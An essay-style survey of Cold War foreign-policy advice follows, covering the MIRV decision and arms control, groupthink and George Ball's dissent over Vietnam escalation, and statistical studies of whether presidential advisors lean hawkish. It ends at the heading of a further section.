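The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States, with 1,607 on land and 740 on submarines against 1,054 and 656. It did not limit MIRVs, with which the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. Kissinger told senators he was confident the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement's five years, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

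The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs on land-based missiles in the mid-1970s. Because its missiles were larger, it could put more and heavier warheads on each one. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the agreement, had warned in 1972 that this could give the Soviets a lead the United States could not reduce. Americans then began to worry that their own silos were vulnerable, and the Air Force developed a larger missile, the MX, with ten warheads.

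In 1974, after negotiating a preliminary agreement that would let each side put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Krepon doubts his candor, because everyone involved could foresee the consequences. The record supports Krepon. In June 1969 Smith's agency sent Kissinger a prediction that the Soviets could put eight warheads on the SS-9 by 1978. The Soviets never put MIRVs on that missile, but by 1976 its successor carried eight to ten warheads. In his 1979 memoirs, Kissinger again called MIRVs "crucial."

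### A reaction to the Soviets, or a product of Washington

Arms races are usually explained as rivals reacting to each other. Allison and Frederic Morris argued in a 1975 article in *Daedalus* that forces inside governments, such as the services' missions and long development programs, often explain weapons better. MIRV fits the internal explanation at first and the rivalry explanation later. When the Pentagon made its main decisions in 1964, the United States had 834 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 190. By mid-1970 the Soviet total was 1,299 and still growing, while the American total had stopped at 1,054, which gave the program a stronger justification than it had at the start.

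Laird wrote in 1985 that MIRVs were the only feasible response because Congress was hostile to defense spending. That is a serious argument against the United States giving them up alone, but a weaker one against Smith's proposal, which would also have stopped new Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union might have refused, but the United States never made a clear enough offer to find out. The Soviets may also have wanted MIRVs whatever the Americans did.

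Green and Long argue that successive presidents in the 1970s sought more accurate warheads mainly because they thought the nuclear balance would affect Soviet behavior and allies' confidence, and that domestic interests slowed the effort more often than they advanced it. Their evidence that the services were reluctant is strong. Their evidence about motives is less conclusive, because officials at a White House meeting will usually give strategic reasons for what they want. They record one exception from the election year of 1976, when President Ford told his advisors how he would answer charges that the country was falling behind.

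### The critics of bureaucratic politics

In "Are Bureaucracies Important?" (1972), Stephen Krasner objected that presidents choose the senior officials and decide whom to listen to. He warned that blaming the bureaucracy lets elected leaders escape responsibility. The MIRV decision largely supports his argument. McNamara overcame the resistance in both services. Nixon had the option of a ban and rejected it, and in 1972 he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about the arms talks. Still, Hyland's account suggests that a president may avoid a fight because he expects it to be damaging, and such influence leaves little trace in the records.

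Robert Art (1973) argued that the theory of bureaucratic bargaining gave too little weight to domestic politics and to beliefs that a generation of officials shared. In the 1969 disagreement over a MIRV test ban, positions closely matched offices, with the arms-control agency on one side and the Pentagon on the other. But officials in different offices could also share beliefs. Stansfield Turner, an admiral who directed the CIA under President Carter, had no missile program to defend at the agency. He told Carter that he did not expect growing American vulnerability to tempt the Soviets to attack, but that the appearance of Soviet superiority was unacceptable.

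Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (1992) argued that Allison's bargaining model was too complex to yield clear predictions and neglected the president's authority over the other bargainers. The MIRV case illustrates the first problem. A supporter of the theory can attribute the Air Force's resistance to a desire to protect its bombers, but could have attributed support to a desire for more warheads. Halperin's idea of a service's real work leaves less room to explain either outcome, though he published it after the services had shown their preferences.

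Edward Rhodes (1994) tested the theory on many Navy decisions instead of one. If careers shape advice, what the Navy buys should change when its top officer is an aviator instead of a submariner. Rhodes found that the officer's branch did little to explain what the Navy bought, and that ideas about naval warfare explained more. One vivid case can't outweigh this result, but Rhodes studied choices within a service, where rivalry may be weaker than between services.

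The best explanation of MIRV is that its supporters had different reasons for agreeing to it. McNamara wanted to avoid building more missiles, the Air Force accepted more warheads when it could not get more missiles, and Nixon wanted an advantage over the Soviets. Greenwood similarly concluded that the explanation had to include technology, bureaucratic process and senior decision makers. Strategic reasons made some response to the Soviet buildup sensible by 1970, but they did not justify Kissinger's confidence that the American lead would last, or the failure to test whether a ban was possible.

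### More weapons and more war

The services wanted MIRVs for the sake of budgets and missions, which is weak evidence of whether officers wanted to fight. McNamara's support for MIRVs counts as hawkish because it favored an arms buildup, but he was using them to resist two larger programs, more Minutemen and a nationwide missile defense. The Special Projects Office allied with doves to protect its own missile.

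The Joint Chiefs could even support arms control when it brought them weapons. Kissinger remarked that the military had stopped complaining about the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) once they "figured out how SALT could get them a bigger military establishment." In 1979 the chiefs endorsed the second SALT agreement only a week after the government announced that it would buy the MX missile. A service that asks for money to prepare for a war benefits from the threat of that war, but may still advise against fighting it.

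Advice about weapons can nevertheless make war more likely. MIRVs made a first strike more tempting, whether or not any service recommended one. In the example of 100 silos, a president whose advisors all want peace would still have to choose between firing first and risking the loss of 84 missiles.

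## Groupthink and George Ball's dissent over Vietnam

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for a cohesive group's habit of suppressing doubt to keep agreement. A small circle of senior advisors may stop arguing because its members value their place in it, whereas rival agencies give a president competing advice because each has its own interests to protect. In his books of 1972 and 1982, Janis used the American escalation in Vietnam as a leading example of groupthink. Vietnam is a hard test for the theory because one senior official, George Ball, opposed the escalation to the president both in writing and in person.

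### Janis's theory

Janis worked from six decisions, according to EBSCO. Four ended badly, and two, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, went well.

He began with the conditions that make groupthink likely. The group has to be cohesive, meaning that its members want to belong to it. The risk rises if the group is isolated from outside experts, has a leader who pushes one option, lacks orderly procedures, or has members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also raises the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or when recent failures or a moral dilemma have shaken their confidence.

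Janis listed eight symptoms of the resulting drive for agreement. Members think the group is invulnerable and take its morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype the enemy. They censor themselves, mistake silence for unanimity and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the leader and the group.

A group in this state makes seven kinds of mistakes. It considers too few options and too few objectives, neglects the risks of its preferred choice, and never reconsiders options it rejected early. It also searches poorly for information, favors information that supports its choice, and makes no plans for failure. Janis thought these mistakes made a bad outcome more likely but did not guarantee one.

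Irving Janis did not think a few symptoms were enough to diagnose groupthink. In a passage that The Psychologist quotes, he required "practically all the symptoms", along with the preceding conditions and the defects in the decision.

Advisors can also agree for other reasons. They may have weighed the evidence separately and reached the same conclusion. They may be obeying the principal, in which case they would change their advice as soon as the principal changed course. Or each may have held the same mistaken belief before joining the group. Many American officials of the 1960s already believed the domino theory, which held that if one Asian country became communist, its neighbors would follow. The online groups that Kertzer and colleagues studied were as biased as individuals, although their members had no long friendships to protect. To show groupthink, a historian needs evidence that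 members suppressed their doubts, or ignored obvious grounds for doubt, to keep the group in agreement.

### Ball's silences and his memoranda

Ball was under secretary of state, the second-ranking official in the State Department. He had often worked as a lawyer in Paris and knew a good deal about France's defeat in Vietnam. In November 1961 he warned President Kennedy that sending combat troops would put 300,000 men in the jungle within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy, but the American force passed 300,000 in 1966.

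Ball then kept his doubts mostly to himself for almost three years, as Mark White shows in *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* (2007). He attended 25 meetings on Vietnam with Kennedy without repeating his warning. In August 1963 he pressed for a coup against South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, which deepened American responsibility for the weak governments that followed. Two days after Kennedy's assassination he heard Lyndon Johnson say, "I will not lose in Vietnam," and did not object. In August 1964 he helped draft the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, in which Congress gave Johnson broad authority to use force. White thinks Ball kept quiet to preserve his influence.

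In September 1964 Ball argued against sending a naval patrol back into the Gulf of Tonkin. Johnson liked having a critic and asked him to continue in the role. On October 5 Ball sent his first long paper, 67 pages, to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor. The table lists his main proposals and their first readers.

| Date | What Ball proposed | First readers | Response |
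|---|---|---|---|
| October 5, 1964 | Negotiate, and accept a coalition government that included the Viet Cong, the communist fighters in the South | Rusk, McNamara, Bundy | All three opposed it at a meeting on November 7 |
| February 13, 1965 | Seek a diplomatic settlement, because bombing would not stop North Vietnam | Johnson | He showed little interest |
| April 21, 1965 | A ceasefire, then elections in the South open to the Viet Cong | Johnson | He was interested, but American officials in Saigon refused to endorse a later version |
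| June 28, 1965 | Withdraw | Rusk, McNamara and others | They kept supporting escalation |
| July 1, 1965 | Compromise before sending large forces into combat | Johnson | Bundy advised him to reject it |

Ball recalled that McNamara treated the October paper "like a poisonous snake" and regarded it as next to treason. Johnson did not see it until late February 1965, when Ball gave a copy to the presidential aide Bill Moyers. Johnson found it fascinating and asked why he had not read it before. By then he had ordered the sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Ball himself had withheld the paper to avoid distracting Johnson during the 1964 campaign, so at least part of the delay was not the work of mindguards. That reason no longer applied after the election, but nobody seems to have given Johnson the paper for more than three months afterward.

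Ball was silent again when the bombing began in February, after the Viet Cong killed eight Americans at an air base at Pleiku. Senator Mike Mansfield spoke against retaliating. Ball later explained that opinion in the room was too strong for an objection to do any good.

### From bombing to 44 battalions

In October 1964, William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, circulated a 42-page memorandum with five courses of action, including a negotiating initiative. He said it contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of, according to the Office of the Historian. The range of options then narrowed. James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, recalled in *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968) that Johnson had asked for as many options as possible and that his advisors converged on bombing. They presented it alongside two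 phony alternatives, which Thomson called blowing up the world and "scuttle-and-run."

In a memo of January 27, 1965, McGeorge Bundy told Johnson that he and McNamara expected the current policy to end in defeat. They asked him to choose between greater military force and negotiation. They favored force but wanted both courses "argued out before you" (The 60s at 50, *Wednesday, January 27, 1965*, 2015).

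Sustained bombing led to requests for ground troops. In April, officials meeting in Honolulu recommended raising American forces in Vietnam to 82,000. McNamara defended the increase partly as a way to avoid serious losses among the troops already there, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. On June 7 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for 44 battalions, 34 American and 10 allied. On July 20 McNamara proposed a force of about 175,000 by the end of the year, with perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966, according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*.

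Ball was not always consistent. On June 18 he told Johnson he could accept a larger force for a trial period, but by July 1 he opposed it. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (1965), he wrote that "no one can assure you that we can beat the Viet Cong," however many hundred thousand foreign troops the United States sent. He argued that once American casualties were heavy, the country could not stop short of its full objectives without humiliation, and that humiliation was more likely than achieving them. That evening Bundy advised Johnson to "listen hard" to Ball and "then reject his proposal."

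The main meetings took place on July 21. Before Johnson arrived, his advisors, including Ball, discussed how to announce the decision. Bundy suggested that Rusk follow the president's speech with a "statement of total unanimity," according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*. When Johnson arrived, he asked what alternatives he had. Ball said he doubted that the United States could win, but that he would be committed if the decision was to go ahead. When Johnson asked whether they could discuss withdrawal fully, Ball said, "I have had my day in court." Johnson let him present his case that afternoon.

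Ball predicted a long war with, at best, a messy end. He showed Johnson a chart of how casualties had affected public support during the Korean War. He suggested making demands that the South Vietnamese government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave, and he admitted that North Vietnam would then take control of the country. Johnson objected that the United States would look like a paper tiger and break the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would look worse if the mightiest power in the world could not defeat guerrillas. Nobody else at the meeting supported withdrawal.

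Johnson also asked why North Vietnam would not match another 100,000 Americans with 100,000 men of its own. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that larger enemy units would be easier to destroy. He put the chance that North Vietnam would send more troops at 50-50, but the notes record no plan for that case.

Johnson went on consulting for several days. His close friend Clark Clifford read Ball's memoranda on the night of July 22 and found them persuasive. Clifford repeated many of their arguments to Johnson at Camp David on July 25, but by then, White writes, Johnson could not be persuaded to change course. On July 28 Johnson announced an immediate increase to 125,000 men and said more would follow. He did not follow McNamara's recommendation to call up the reserves. About 184,000 American troops were in Vietnam at the end of the year.

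### How the group absorbed its dissenter

Thomson called what happened to Ball "the domestication of dissenters." Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak at intervals as the escalation continued. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had given the dovish case a hearing. Thomson's own White House superior used to call Thomson his "favorite dove."

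A critic with an official role is easy to discount. Suppose a president thinks a plan is as likely to be bad as good. If an advisor objects to 90 percent of bad plans and 20 percent of good ones, an objection raises the chance that the plan is bad to 82 percent. If the advisor's job is to object to every plan, an objection leaves the chance at 50 percent. Ball had sincerely held his views since 1961, but colleagues who treated him as the official critic could dismiss his objections as routine. They could still have weighed his arguments on their merits, and Johnson sometimes did.

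Johnson also limited the spread of dissent. In February 1965 Ball reported that Llewellyn Thompson, a leading Soviet specialist, shared his doubts about bombing. White concludes that Johnson disliked seeing Ball win converts and thought one devil's advocate was enough.

Other doubters kept quiet because of what Thomson called the "effectiveness" trap. An official stays silent on one issue to keep influence for the next, and so never finds the right moment to object. Thomson also wrote that diplomats in Saigon remembered how Senate committees had attacked colleagues who reported candidly from China in the 1940s. Their silence was self-censorship, but they feared for their careers more than for group harmony, so incentives around blame explain it at least as well as groupthink does.

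### Rival readings

Larry Berman, in *Planning a Tragedy* (1982), argued that Johnson had largely decided before the July meetings and used them to build a consensus. A July 17 cable supports this view. In it, McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, told McNamara, who was in Saigon, that Johnson currently intended to go ahead with the 34 American battalions. The talk of announcements before Johnson entered the July 21 meeting also fits Berman's account. Yet Johnson's doubts do not sound staged. On July 2 he told McNamara in private that the proposals depressed him and asked whether there was any assurance of winning, according to University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*. He may have made up his mind and still hoped someone would show him a way out.

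Fredrik Logevall dates the real choice earlier. In *Choosing War* (1999) he argued that Johnson and his senior aides passed up chances to leave Vietnam between late 1963 and early 1965, although allied governments, leading senators and much of the press doubted that the war was wise. In his account they knew about the alternatives but did not want them, because they feared for their country's credibility, their party's and their own.

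Both readings give Johnson more responsibility than Janis's theory does. McGeorge Bundy supported them in a 1969 interview for the LBJ Library. He said that if Johnson had sided with Ball against Rusk, the decision would have stuck, and that he and McNamara would have accepted it. Such obedience would suggest that the agreement around Johnson depended on what Johnson wanted. But Bundy had an interest in saying this after the war had gone badly, because it moved responsibility to the president.

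Francis Bator, another Johnson aide, traced the choices of July 1965 to domestic politics. His *No Good Choices*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that nobody can understand them without considering Johnson's passion for his domestic program. On this view, Johnson feared that either withdrawing or fully mobilizing would cost him the votes he needed in Congress, where the Medicare and voting rights bills were close to final passage. That would explain why he sent the troops but kept the reserves at home.

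In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon's secret history of the war, and Richard Betts argued that the decision-making system worked. In their account, doubts and pessimistic forecasts reached the president, and successive leaders understood that victory was unlikely and did what they thought necessary to avoid losing. In 1965 John McNaughton, McNamara's chief civilian advisor on Vietnam, gave 70 percent of the weight in American aims to avoiding a humiliating defeat and 10 percent to a better life for the South Vietnamese, according to the Pentagon history in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)*.

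If Gelb and Betts are right, Ball and Johnson could have agreed on the odds of victory and still disagreed about the war. Suppose that fighting does 20 units of harm, win or lose, and that losing after a fight does 10 more than withdrawing now. If withdrawal does 30 units of harm, fighting makes sense only if the chance of victory is above 75 percent. If withdrawal does 100, a 28 percent chance is enough. Johnson thought withdrawal would be very harmful. In the memoir passage reprinted as *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, he wrote that he was convinced retreat would open the path to a third world war. Ball needed to persuade him that losing South Vietnam was bearable, and he could not do that with a gloomier forecast of the fighting.

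Divisions between soldiers and civilians also fit poorly with the idea of a single cohesive group. Thomson recalled that some State Department officials who wanted peace opposed bombing and proposed ground troops as a bargaining chip. Many officers wanted bombing because they dreaded another land war in Asia. Johnson eventually used both. H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian, argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that Johnson and McNamara misled the Joint Chiefs and the public. He also argued that the chiefs, divided by service rivalry, failed to say plainly how much force they thought the war required.

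Groupthink fits the autumn of 1964 better than July 1965. By Thomson's account, the options narrowed that autumn, and some planners expected North Vietnam to ask for talks after six weeks of bombing. When someone asked what would happen if it did not, the answer was another four weeks of bombing. In July, Johnson invited objections, and Bundy (1965), who backed McNamara, listed the case against "a war we can't fight and win." This discussion of possible failure fits poorly with the illusion of invulnerability, a symptom of groupthink.

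### Tests of the theory

Researchers have had trouble confirming groupthink as Janis described it. Philip Tetlock and four colleagues (1992) had people read historical accounts of well-known decisions and rate how the groups had behaved. The ratings largely matched Janis's division between groupthink and careful deliberation. Faulty procedures and leadership predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and stress did not. Since Janis put cohesion at the center, these results support his description of bad meetings more than his explanation of them. The ratings also relied on accounts by historians who knew how each decision had turned out.

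Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that were unavailable to Janis. He found little support for groupthink in either case and thought Kennedy's and Johnson's political calculations explained more. James Esser's review the same year found little support in laboratory experiments for the idea that cohesion leads to groupthink, though directive leaders did tend to reduce discussion. Robert Baron (2005) argued that symptoms such as self-censorship occur in many kinds of groups, including ones without the conditions Janis thought led to groupthink.

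Longley and Pruitt (1980) called the theory "a grab-bag of phenomena" that happened to occur together in six cases, and a McGraw Hill textbook repeats this criticism. Janis also chose most of his cases because they had failed, so he could not tell how often successful groups had the same symptoms. His central claim about anxiety still has defenders. The conceptual paper *Anxiety and defective decision making* proposes a mechanism for it but reports no new test.

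### How good Ball's advice was

Ball was right that the war would be long, that American casualties would erode public support, and that superior technology would not defeat the guerrillas. More than 58,000 Americans died, and North Vietnam took the South in 1975. But he was wrong about China. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, written in early 1966, predicted that sustained bombing would "more than likely" lead to war with China. China sent engineers and antiaircraft troops to North Vietnam but never went to war with the United States.

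Nobody can check Ball's claim that withdrawal in 1965 would have done little harm. America's main alliances survived the defeat of 1975, and Thailand, which he had called the main problem, did not become communist. But Laos and Cambodia did, and defenders of the war say the years of fighting gave other neighbors time to grow stronger.

The New York Review of Books notes that Ball left the government in the fall of 1966, discouraged by the war but not in protest. He later told WGBH that he had not stopped the escalation but might have slowed it. Ball had forecast the war's course to Johnson with considerable accuracy before Johnson committed the troops. Johnson sent them anyway because he feared losing South Vietnam more than he feared the war Ball described.

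## Whether advisors are hawkish in general or only sometimes

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) tried to cover as many of the people who discussed foreign policy with American presidents during the Cold War as the archives allowed. They collected records of 2,685 meetings from 1947 to 1988, almost all of them between a president and his advisors. Just under 30 percent were formal meetings of the National Security Council, and the rest were informal, some with a single advisor. They split the records into 104,504 uninterrupted remarks by 1,134 speakers.

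They first read about a tenth of the meetings by hand. Presidents asked someone else for information or an opinion in roughly a third of their remarks, and participants disagreed openly in 64 percent of the meetings. Doubters therefore did not usually stay completely silent, although a president can ask for objections and then ignore them, as Johnson did in July 1965.

### Scoring officials from their biographies

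To test whether hawks give hawkish advice, the researchers measured hawkishness separately from the advice, using a 1976 survey of 2,119 American leaders. They gave each respondent a score between 0 and 1 by averaging the answers to fifteen questions. These covered topics such as the domino theory, Soviet expansion and whether the United States had fought in Vietnam with a "no win" approach. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict the scores from party, education, decade of birth, and military and diplomatic service, and applied it to the officials' biographies to estimate how hawkish each official was.

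Being a serving military officer raised the predicted score by about 0.15 and being a Republican raised it by 0.09, while being a Democrat and holding a doctorate each lowered it by 0.09. Democrats were the more hawkish party early in the Cold War, so the researchers adjusted the party weights for senior officials according to when they served.

In the appendix to *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, the researchers tested the model behind the scores by training it on 70 percent of the survey and predicting the hawkishness of the remaining respondents. Predicted and actual hawkishness had a correlation of 0.53, and the model explained about 28 percent of the variation between people. It made strong hawks and doves look more moderate than they were. It also learned almost nothing about career diplomats, who were fewer than 1 percent of the survey respondents but more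 than a quarter of the officials.

The scores are therefore unreliable for any one person. Ball and Dean Rusk were both Democrats born in 1909, but the model treats Rusk's master's degree as a stronger sign of dovishness than Ball's law degree. By a rough calculation from the model's average weights, Rusk would come out slightly more dovish than Ball, although Rusk supported escalation in Vietnam and Ball opposed it. Errors like this matter less in averages over hundreds of officials.

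The officials' words give some support to the scores. Within an administration, the most hawkish speaker used fewer words associated with diplomacy than the most dovish one, a gap equal to about 73 percent of the average rate. The researchers also read records of another 425 meetings, looking for recommendations to coerce or fight an adversary. Officials at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to make such a recommendation than officials at the 20th.

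### How much the hawks mattered

The researchers then found 950 presidential decisions about adversaries. Of these, 248 were cooperative and 702 were conflictual, a category that ranges from lodging a protest or raising military spending to using force. For each meeting, they averaged the advisors' scores, giving more weight to those who spoke more often.

Suppose a president hears two advisors with hawkishness scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The average, weighted by how much each speaks, is 0.45 if the hawk makes a quarter of the remarks and 0.55 if he makes three quarters. In the main statistical model, that rise of 0.1 multiplies the expected number of conflictual decisions by e^(2.98 × 0.1), or about 1.35. Going from the most dovish group in the records to the most hawkish more than triples the expected number. The model controls for the topic of the meeting, the number of people present and the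 agencies they came from. The result also holds when the researchers compare meetings only within the same administration.

The link was clear in formal meetings. In informal ones it disappeared with all the controls in place, but those meetings produced only 203 conflictual decisions, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The link may also be weaker in crises. In the model that counts conflictual decisions, a rise of 0.1 in the advisors' average goes with about 62 percent more such decisions in calm periods but only about 6 percent more during crises. This is weak evidence, because the difference vanishes when cooperative decisions are subtracted from conflictual ones. It is still a reason for caution, since presidents make most choices between war and peace in crises.

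Presidents' own hawkishness did not predict conflictual decisions. The sample has only eight presidents, so one can change the result, and Eisenhower made a great many conflictual decisions even though both the model and a panel of 14 scholars rated him as fairly dovish.

Jost and colleagues give good evidence that it matters which advisors take part in a decision, but their method could not show that advisors as a class are too hawkish. If every advisor in the records had been 0.2 more hawkish than the facts warranted, the gaps between hawks and doves would be the same, and so would the estimated effect of moving from one to the other. A score of 0.5 does not mark sound judgment either, because it only describes someone's answers to questions about communism and Vietnam.

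The three-to-one ratio of conflictual to cooperative decisions also does not show that advisors are hawkish in general, because all of these decisions concerned adversaries and the ratio changed greatly over time.

| Administration | Conflictual | Cooperative | Share conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 88 | 14 | 86% |
| Eisenhower | 329 | 88 | 79% |
| Kennedy | 100 | 24 | 81% |
| Johnson | 65 | 26 | 71% |
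| Nixon | 43 | 32 | 57% |
| Ford | 20 | 36 | 36% |
| Carter | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Reagan | 45 | 18 | 71% |

Many records from the Carter and Reagan years are still secret, and government historians chose which informal meetings to publish. Even so, a constant hawkish lean would not explain why the share fell from 86 percent to 36 and then rose to 71. Events and presidential strategy probably explain most of the change, since Truman fought in Korea while Ford inherited Nixon's policy of easing tensions. The table counts what presidents decided, so advisors could have leaned hawkish throughout while some presidents resisted them.

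### What an advisor's office changes

The bureaucratic politics view predicts that Pentagon officials will favor force more than diplomats do. Schub tested this on 61 crises from the Eisenhower through the Carter administrations in which a president and his advisors considered using force. He compared civilians at the State and Defense departments and left out uniformed officers, whose experience of combat might make them more cautious. For each crisis, he judged which department took the more aggressive position.

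Pentagon civilians and diplomats differed little in nearly half of the 61 crises. The Pentagon civilians were more aggressive in 30 percent and the diplomats in 25 percent, a gap of about three crises. This counts against the idea that advisors' offices determine what they recommend, at least in a crisis, when the president is watching closely and can dismiss an advisor who slants the facts. Schub did not extend the claim to long-term strategy, so it is consistent with the fights over MIRVs.

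Offices did affect what advisors talked about and how sure they sounded. Schub hand-coded 475 passages as military (about an enemy's forces and bases, for example) or political (about its domestic politics, its resolve or what would follow a victory). A program he trained on these passages sorted 88 percent of them correctly in tests. Across 5,404 memos and remarks, State Department officials were more likely to discuss politics. They also used about 12 percent more words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". The gap was about 38 percent when each department discussed its own specialty, though with a wide margin of error.

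In 1969, after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, Defense officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbors, while diplomats considered how the Soviets and North Koreans would react. Before the 1965 intervention in the Dominican Republic, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the country, but the State Department's Thomas Mann told President Johnson that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were "still uncertain."

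Even without hawkish advisors, a president could become too willing to fight if firm estimates of how to defeat an army crowd out uncertain ones about what comes afterward. Schub sees a similar pattern in the 2003 Iraq War. As coalition forces entered Basra, President Bush reportedly wondered why the Iraqis weren't cheering. The war planning had included little advice from the agencies best equipped to judge Iraqi politics. But a firm estimate can also favor peace, as when an enemy's army is plainly too large to attack.

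### Soldiers and civilians

Richard Betts examined the advice of military officers, the group outsiders most often expect to want war, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977). Schub later borrowed his method of comparing positions crisis by crisis. Betts found that military chiefs were often no keener than civilian leaders to begin an intervention. But once American forces were fighting, the chiefs tended to want more force, used faster and with fewer restrictions. The officers who dreaded another land war in Asia, and then wanted heavier bombing of North Vietnam, fit this pattern.

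Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi reached a similar conclusion with different methods in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004). They surveyed officers and civilian leaders and examined American disputes since 1816. When more of the country's political leaders were veterans, the United States started fewer military disputes but used more force in those it did start. In the surveys, officers were less willing than civilians without military service to fight for humanitarian reasons or to change how another country is governed.

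This seems to conflict with the scores Jost and colleagues gave officers, in which military rank was the strongest sign of hawkishness. In their appendix they also cite surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2000s, including one by Jost, Meshkin and Schub (2022), and conclude that hawkish dispositions cluster in military organizations. Part of the disagreement is about what "hawkish" means. About a third of the fifteen survey questions concern how to fight a war, such as whether the United States had restricted its air power too much in Vietnam or whether military goals should govern the use of force. An officer who opposed entering a war, but wanted to fight without limits once it began, would score high on those questions. Betts would count the same officer as cautious about entering the war and aggressive about how to fight it.

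The 425 meetings suggest that general attitudes predict specific advice, but if so, officers should recommend starting interventions more often than Betts found. Officers may know more about what they would lose in a given operation. Or the 72 percent figure may mostly reflect differences among civilians, because serving officers made up only about 12 percent of the speakers. A separate count of officers' recommendations before and after the first use of force would help settle the disagreement.

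### Why presidents might appoint hawks

The presidents in these studies chose most of their advisors, but Jost and colleagues found little sign that hawkish presidents hired hawks. If they had, the advisors' influence would have been the president's own. Differences between administrations accounted for only about 4 to 18 percent of the variation in hawkishness, so most administrations contained both hawks and doves.

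Malis (2023), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, offers a reason why presidents of both parties might still prefer advisors more hawkish than themselves. In his mathematical model, a leader chooses an advisor with a known leaning, and a foreign government then decides whether to provoke the leader's country. If it does, the leader hears the advice and decides whether to retaliate. For example, if the foreign government gains 10 from an unpunished provocation and loses 20 if the leader retaliates, it will act only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below one in three. It would therefore provoke a leader who would retaliate 25 percent of the time. If following a hawkish advisor would raise that chance to 40 percent, the foreign government holds back and the leader never has to retaliate.

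Appointing a hawkish advisor deters adversaries only if the leader would really follow the advice, because he can overrule or dismiss the advisor at any time. A leader who relies on slanted advice will also sometimes retaliate when voters would not want it. In Malis's model, a leader of either party never gains by choosing an advisor with a dovish slant, and gains from a hawkish one if deterrence matters enough. In 51 democracies from 1966 to 2018, leaders of dovish parties were more likely to appoint hawkish defense ministers than leaders of hawkish parties were to appoint dovish ones, which is consistent with parts of the model. This does not prove motive, since voters' rewards for looking tough could produce the same pattern.

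If Malis is right, hawkish advisors should prevent some confrontations. But Jost and colleagues found that the United States took part in more military disputes in months when the senior members of the National Security Council were more hawkish. Both could be true if hawks deter some foreign provocations but persuade presidents to start or join other disputes. If deterrence were the main effect, though, more hawkish councils should have coincided with fewer disputes.

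### Bargaining with insiders

Elizabeth Saunders argues that advisors influence presidents through their power to hurt them politically as well as through persuasion. An advisor who resigns in protest or complains to Congress can damage a president's standing and endanger the rest of his agenda. A president with a dovish reputation has the most to fear from hawks, because their criticism confirms what voters already suspect. He may therefore go to war, or stay in one longer, to keep their support. A hawkish president already has the hawks' support, and the insiders who might have exposed a weak plan often have little to gain by opposing him early. Bargaining between presidents and their advisors can therefore favor war under either party.

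Jost and colleagues tested an implication of Saunders's earlier work, that dovish presidents give the most weight to their hawkish advisors, but found no significant difference between dovish and hawkish presidents in this respect. They also expected hawkish advisors to have less influence over presidents with more foreign policy experience, since Saunders argues that inexperienced leaders are less able to monitor advisors. They found no sign of this either. Both tests are weak because eight presidents provide few combinations of leader and team, and because the researchers measured an advisor's influence by how much he spoke. A general whose resignation the president fears can affect the decision while saying almost nothing. Saunders and Jost therefore describe two kinds of influence that can operate in the same meeting, and comparing them would require a study that also recorded threats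 and concessions outside the room.

### Which standard of bias the studies can meet

Jost and colleagues come close to reversing the framing test by comparing different advisors to the same president on the same topic. Advisors with different backgrounds still gave different advice, so something besides the facts was affecting it. This would be a hawkish bias if the hawks exaggerated the danger, but not if the doves were complacent, or if both agreed about the danger and differed in how willing they were to fight.

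Schub compares advice from different departments in the same crisis. His results make it less likely that the office a civilian holds makes them lean hawkish in a crisis, but State and Defense could have shared a mistaken belief, as many officials in both departments shared the domino theory. Betts, like Feaver and Gelpi, compares soldiers with civilians, who are not a neutral standard. If civilian leaders are too eager to intervene, the reluctant generals may be right.

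Saunders judges insiders by the public's preferences, and Malis likewise judges a leader's response by what voters would want. A president who appoints a hawk to deter a rival gets the advice he wanted, even if the appointment isn't what the public would want.

None of these studies checks the advice against later evidence. The records contain thousands of recommendations, many of which rest on predictions about what Moscow, Beijing or Hanoi would do next. Researchers could compare those predictions with what the other side's open archives show about its intentions. They could then estimate directly how often hawks and doves were wrong, and in which direction.

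## Science advisors who argued for restraint

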